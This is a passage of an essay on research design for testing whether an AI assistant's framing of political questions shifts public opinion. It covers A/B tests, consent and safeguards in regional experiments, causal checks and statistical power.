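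Researchers have also asked for the results of platforms' internal A/B tests, in which a company gives different versions of a product to different users. If OpenAI had tested two ways of answering political questions, its records would show which users had been randomly assigned to each. Researchers could then survey some of those users about their opinions, with their consent. However, the right to see data does not let researchers order an experiment, so the two-stage design would still need the company's cooperation.

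### Consent when the whole region takes part

Participants in the UBI experiment were volunteers, but a regional experiment couldn't get consent from every resident. Residents couldn't opt out by not using the assistant either, since the experiment would be designed to measure how the framing reached non-users through other people.

A developer might reply that it already changes its defaults for millions of people without asking them or measuring the results. Randomly assigning users to one of two accurate and reasonable defaults adds little risk and shows which has more influence. This is a good argument for comparing defaults the company would be willing to use anyway, but it doesn't justify writing a more slanted one to make the effect easier to detect.

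Some safeguards would be easy to add. The company could announce the study publicly, let users opt out, avoid the months before an election, and give an independent board the power to stop it. An announcement may make people more suspicious of the assistant and weaken the effect, but leaving out the topic and the direction of the framing should reduce this problem. Afterwards, researchers could partly make up for the experiment by showing participants the facts that their version of the assistant had played down.

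### How to judge a future claim

A convincing claim would start with archived answers showing that the assistant's framing of an issue changed on a known date. Opinion on that issue should move in the direction researchers had predicted, and only after the framing changed. It should move more among people with more exposure, and hardly at all on placebo topics. Non-users should move less than users, but more in areas where many people had the new default than in other areas. The shift in opinion should also appear in interviews or votes, which an AI could not have produced. Random assignment makes most of these checks less important, but without it a claim needs nearly all of them.

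The claim that an assistant changed public opinion looks weak if opinion began shifting before the assistant's answers changed, or shifted just as much on topics where its answers stayed the same. A shift that appears only in online surveys may come from AI-written responses. If heavy and light users shift together, the news is a more likely cause than the assistant, unless the assistant's framings spread so widely that light users encounter them as much as heavy users do.

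A large effect found in a small study also deserves suspicion. With 200 areas and no earlier answers, an estimate has to reach about 1.5 points to be statistically significant. If the true effect is half a point, every significant estimate in the right direction will be at least three times the true effect.

When a study finds no significant effect, the width of its confidence interval is more informative than the lack of significance. An estimate of 0.1 points with a range from −0.2 to 0.4 rules out a half-point shift. The same estimate with a range from −1.4 to 1.6 is compatible with both no effect and a shift of 1.5 points. A study needs about as many people to rule out a half-point shift as to detect one.

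A narrow range is not enough if people never saw the framing, or if they had already absorbed it before the study began, as may have happened in the experiments that switched off social media feeds. Researchers can check by asking people about a fact that only the new default emphasised. If its users are no more likely than others to know the fact, the framing probably didn't reach them, and the study provides little evidence about whether it persuades. If they did learn the fact, but a year later their opinions are still within a few tenths of a point of those in untreated areas, the default very probably did not shift the population's opinion on that issue.
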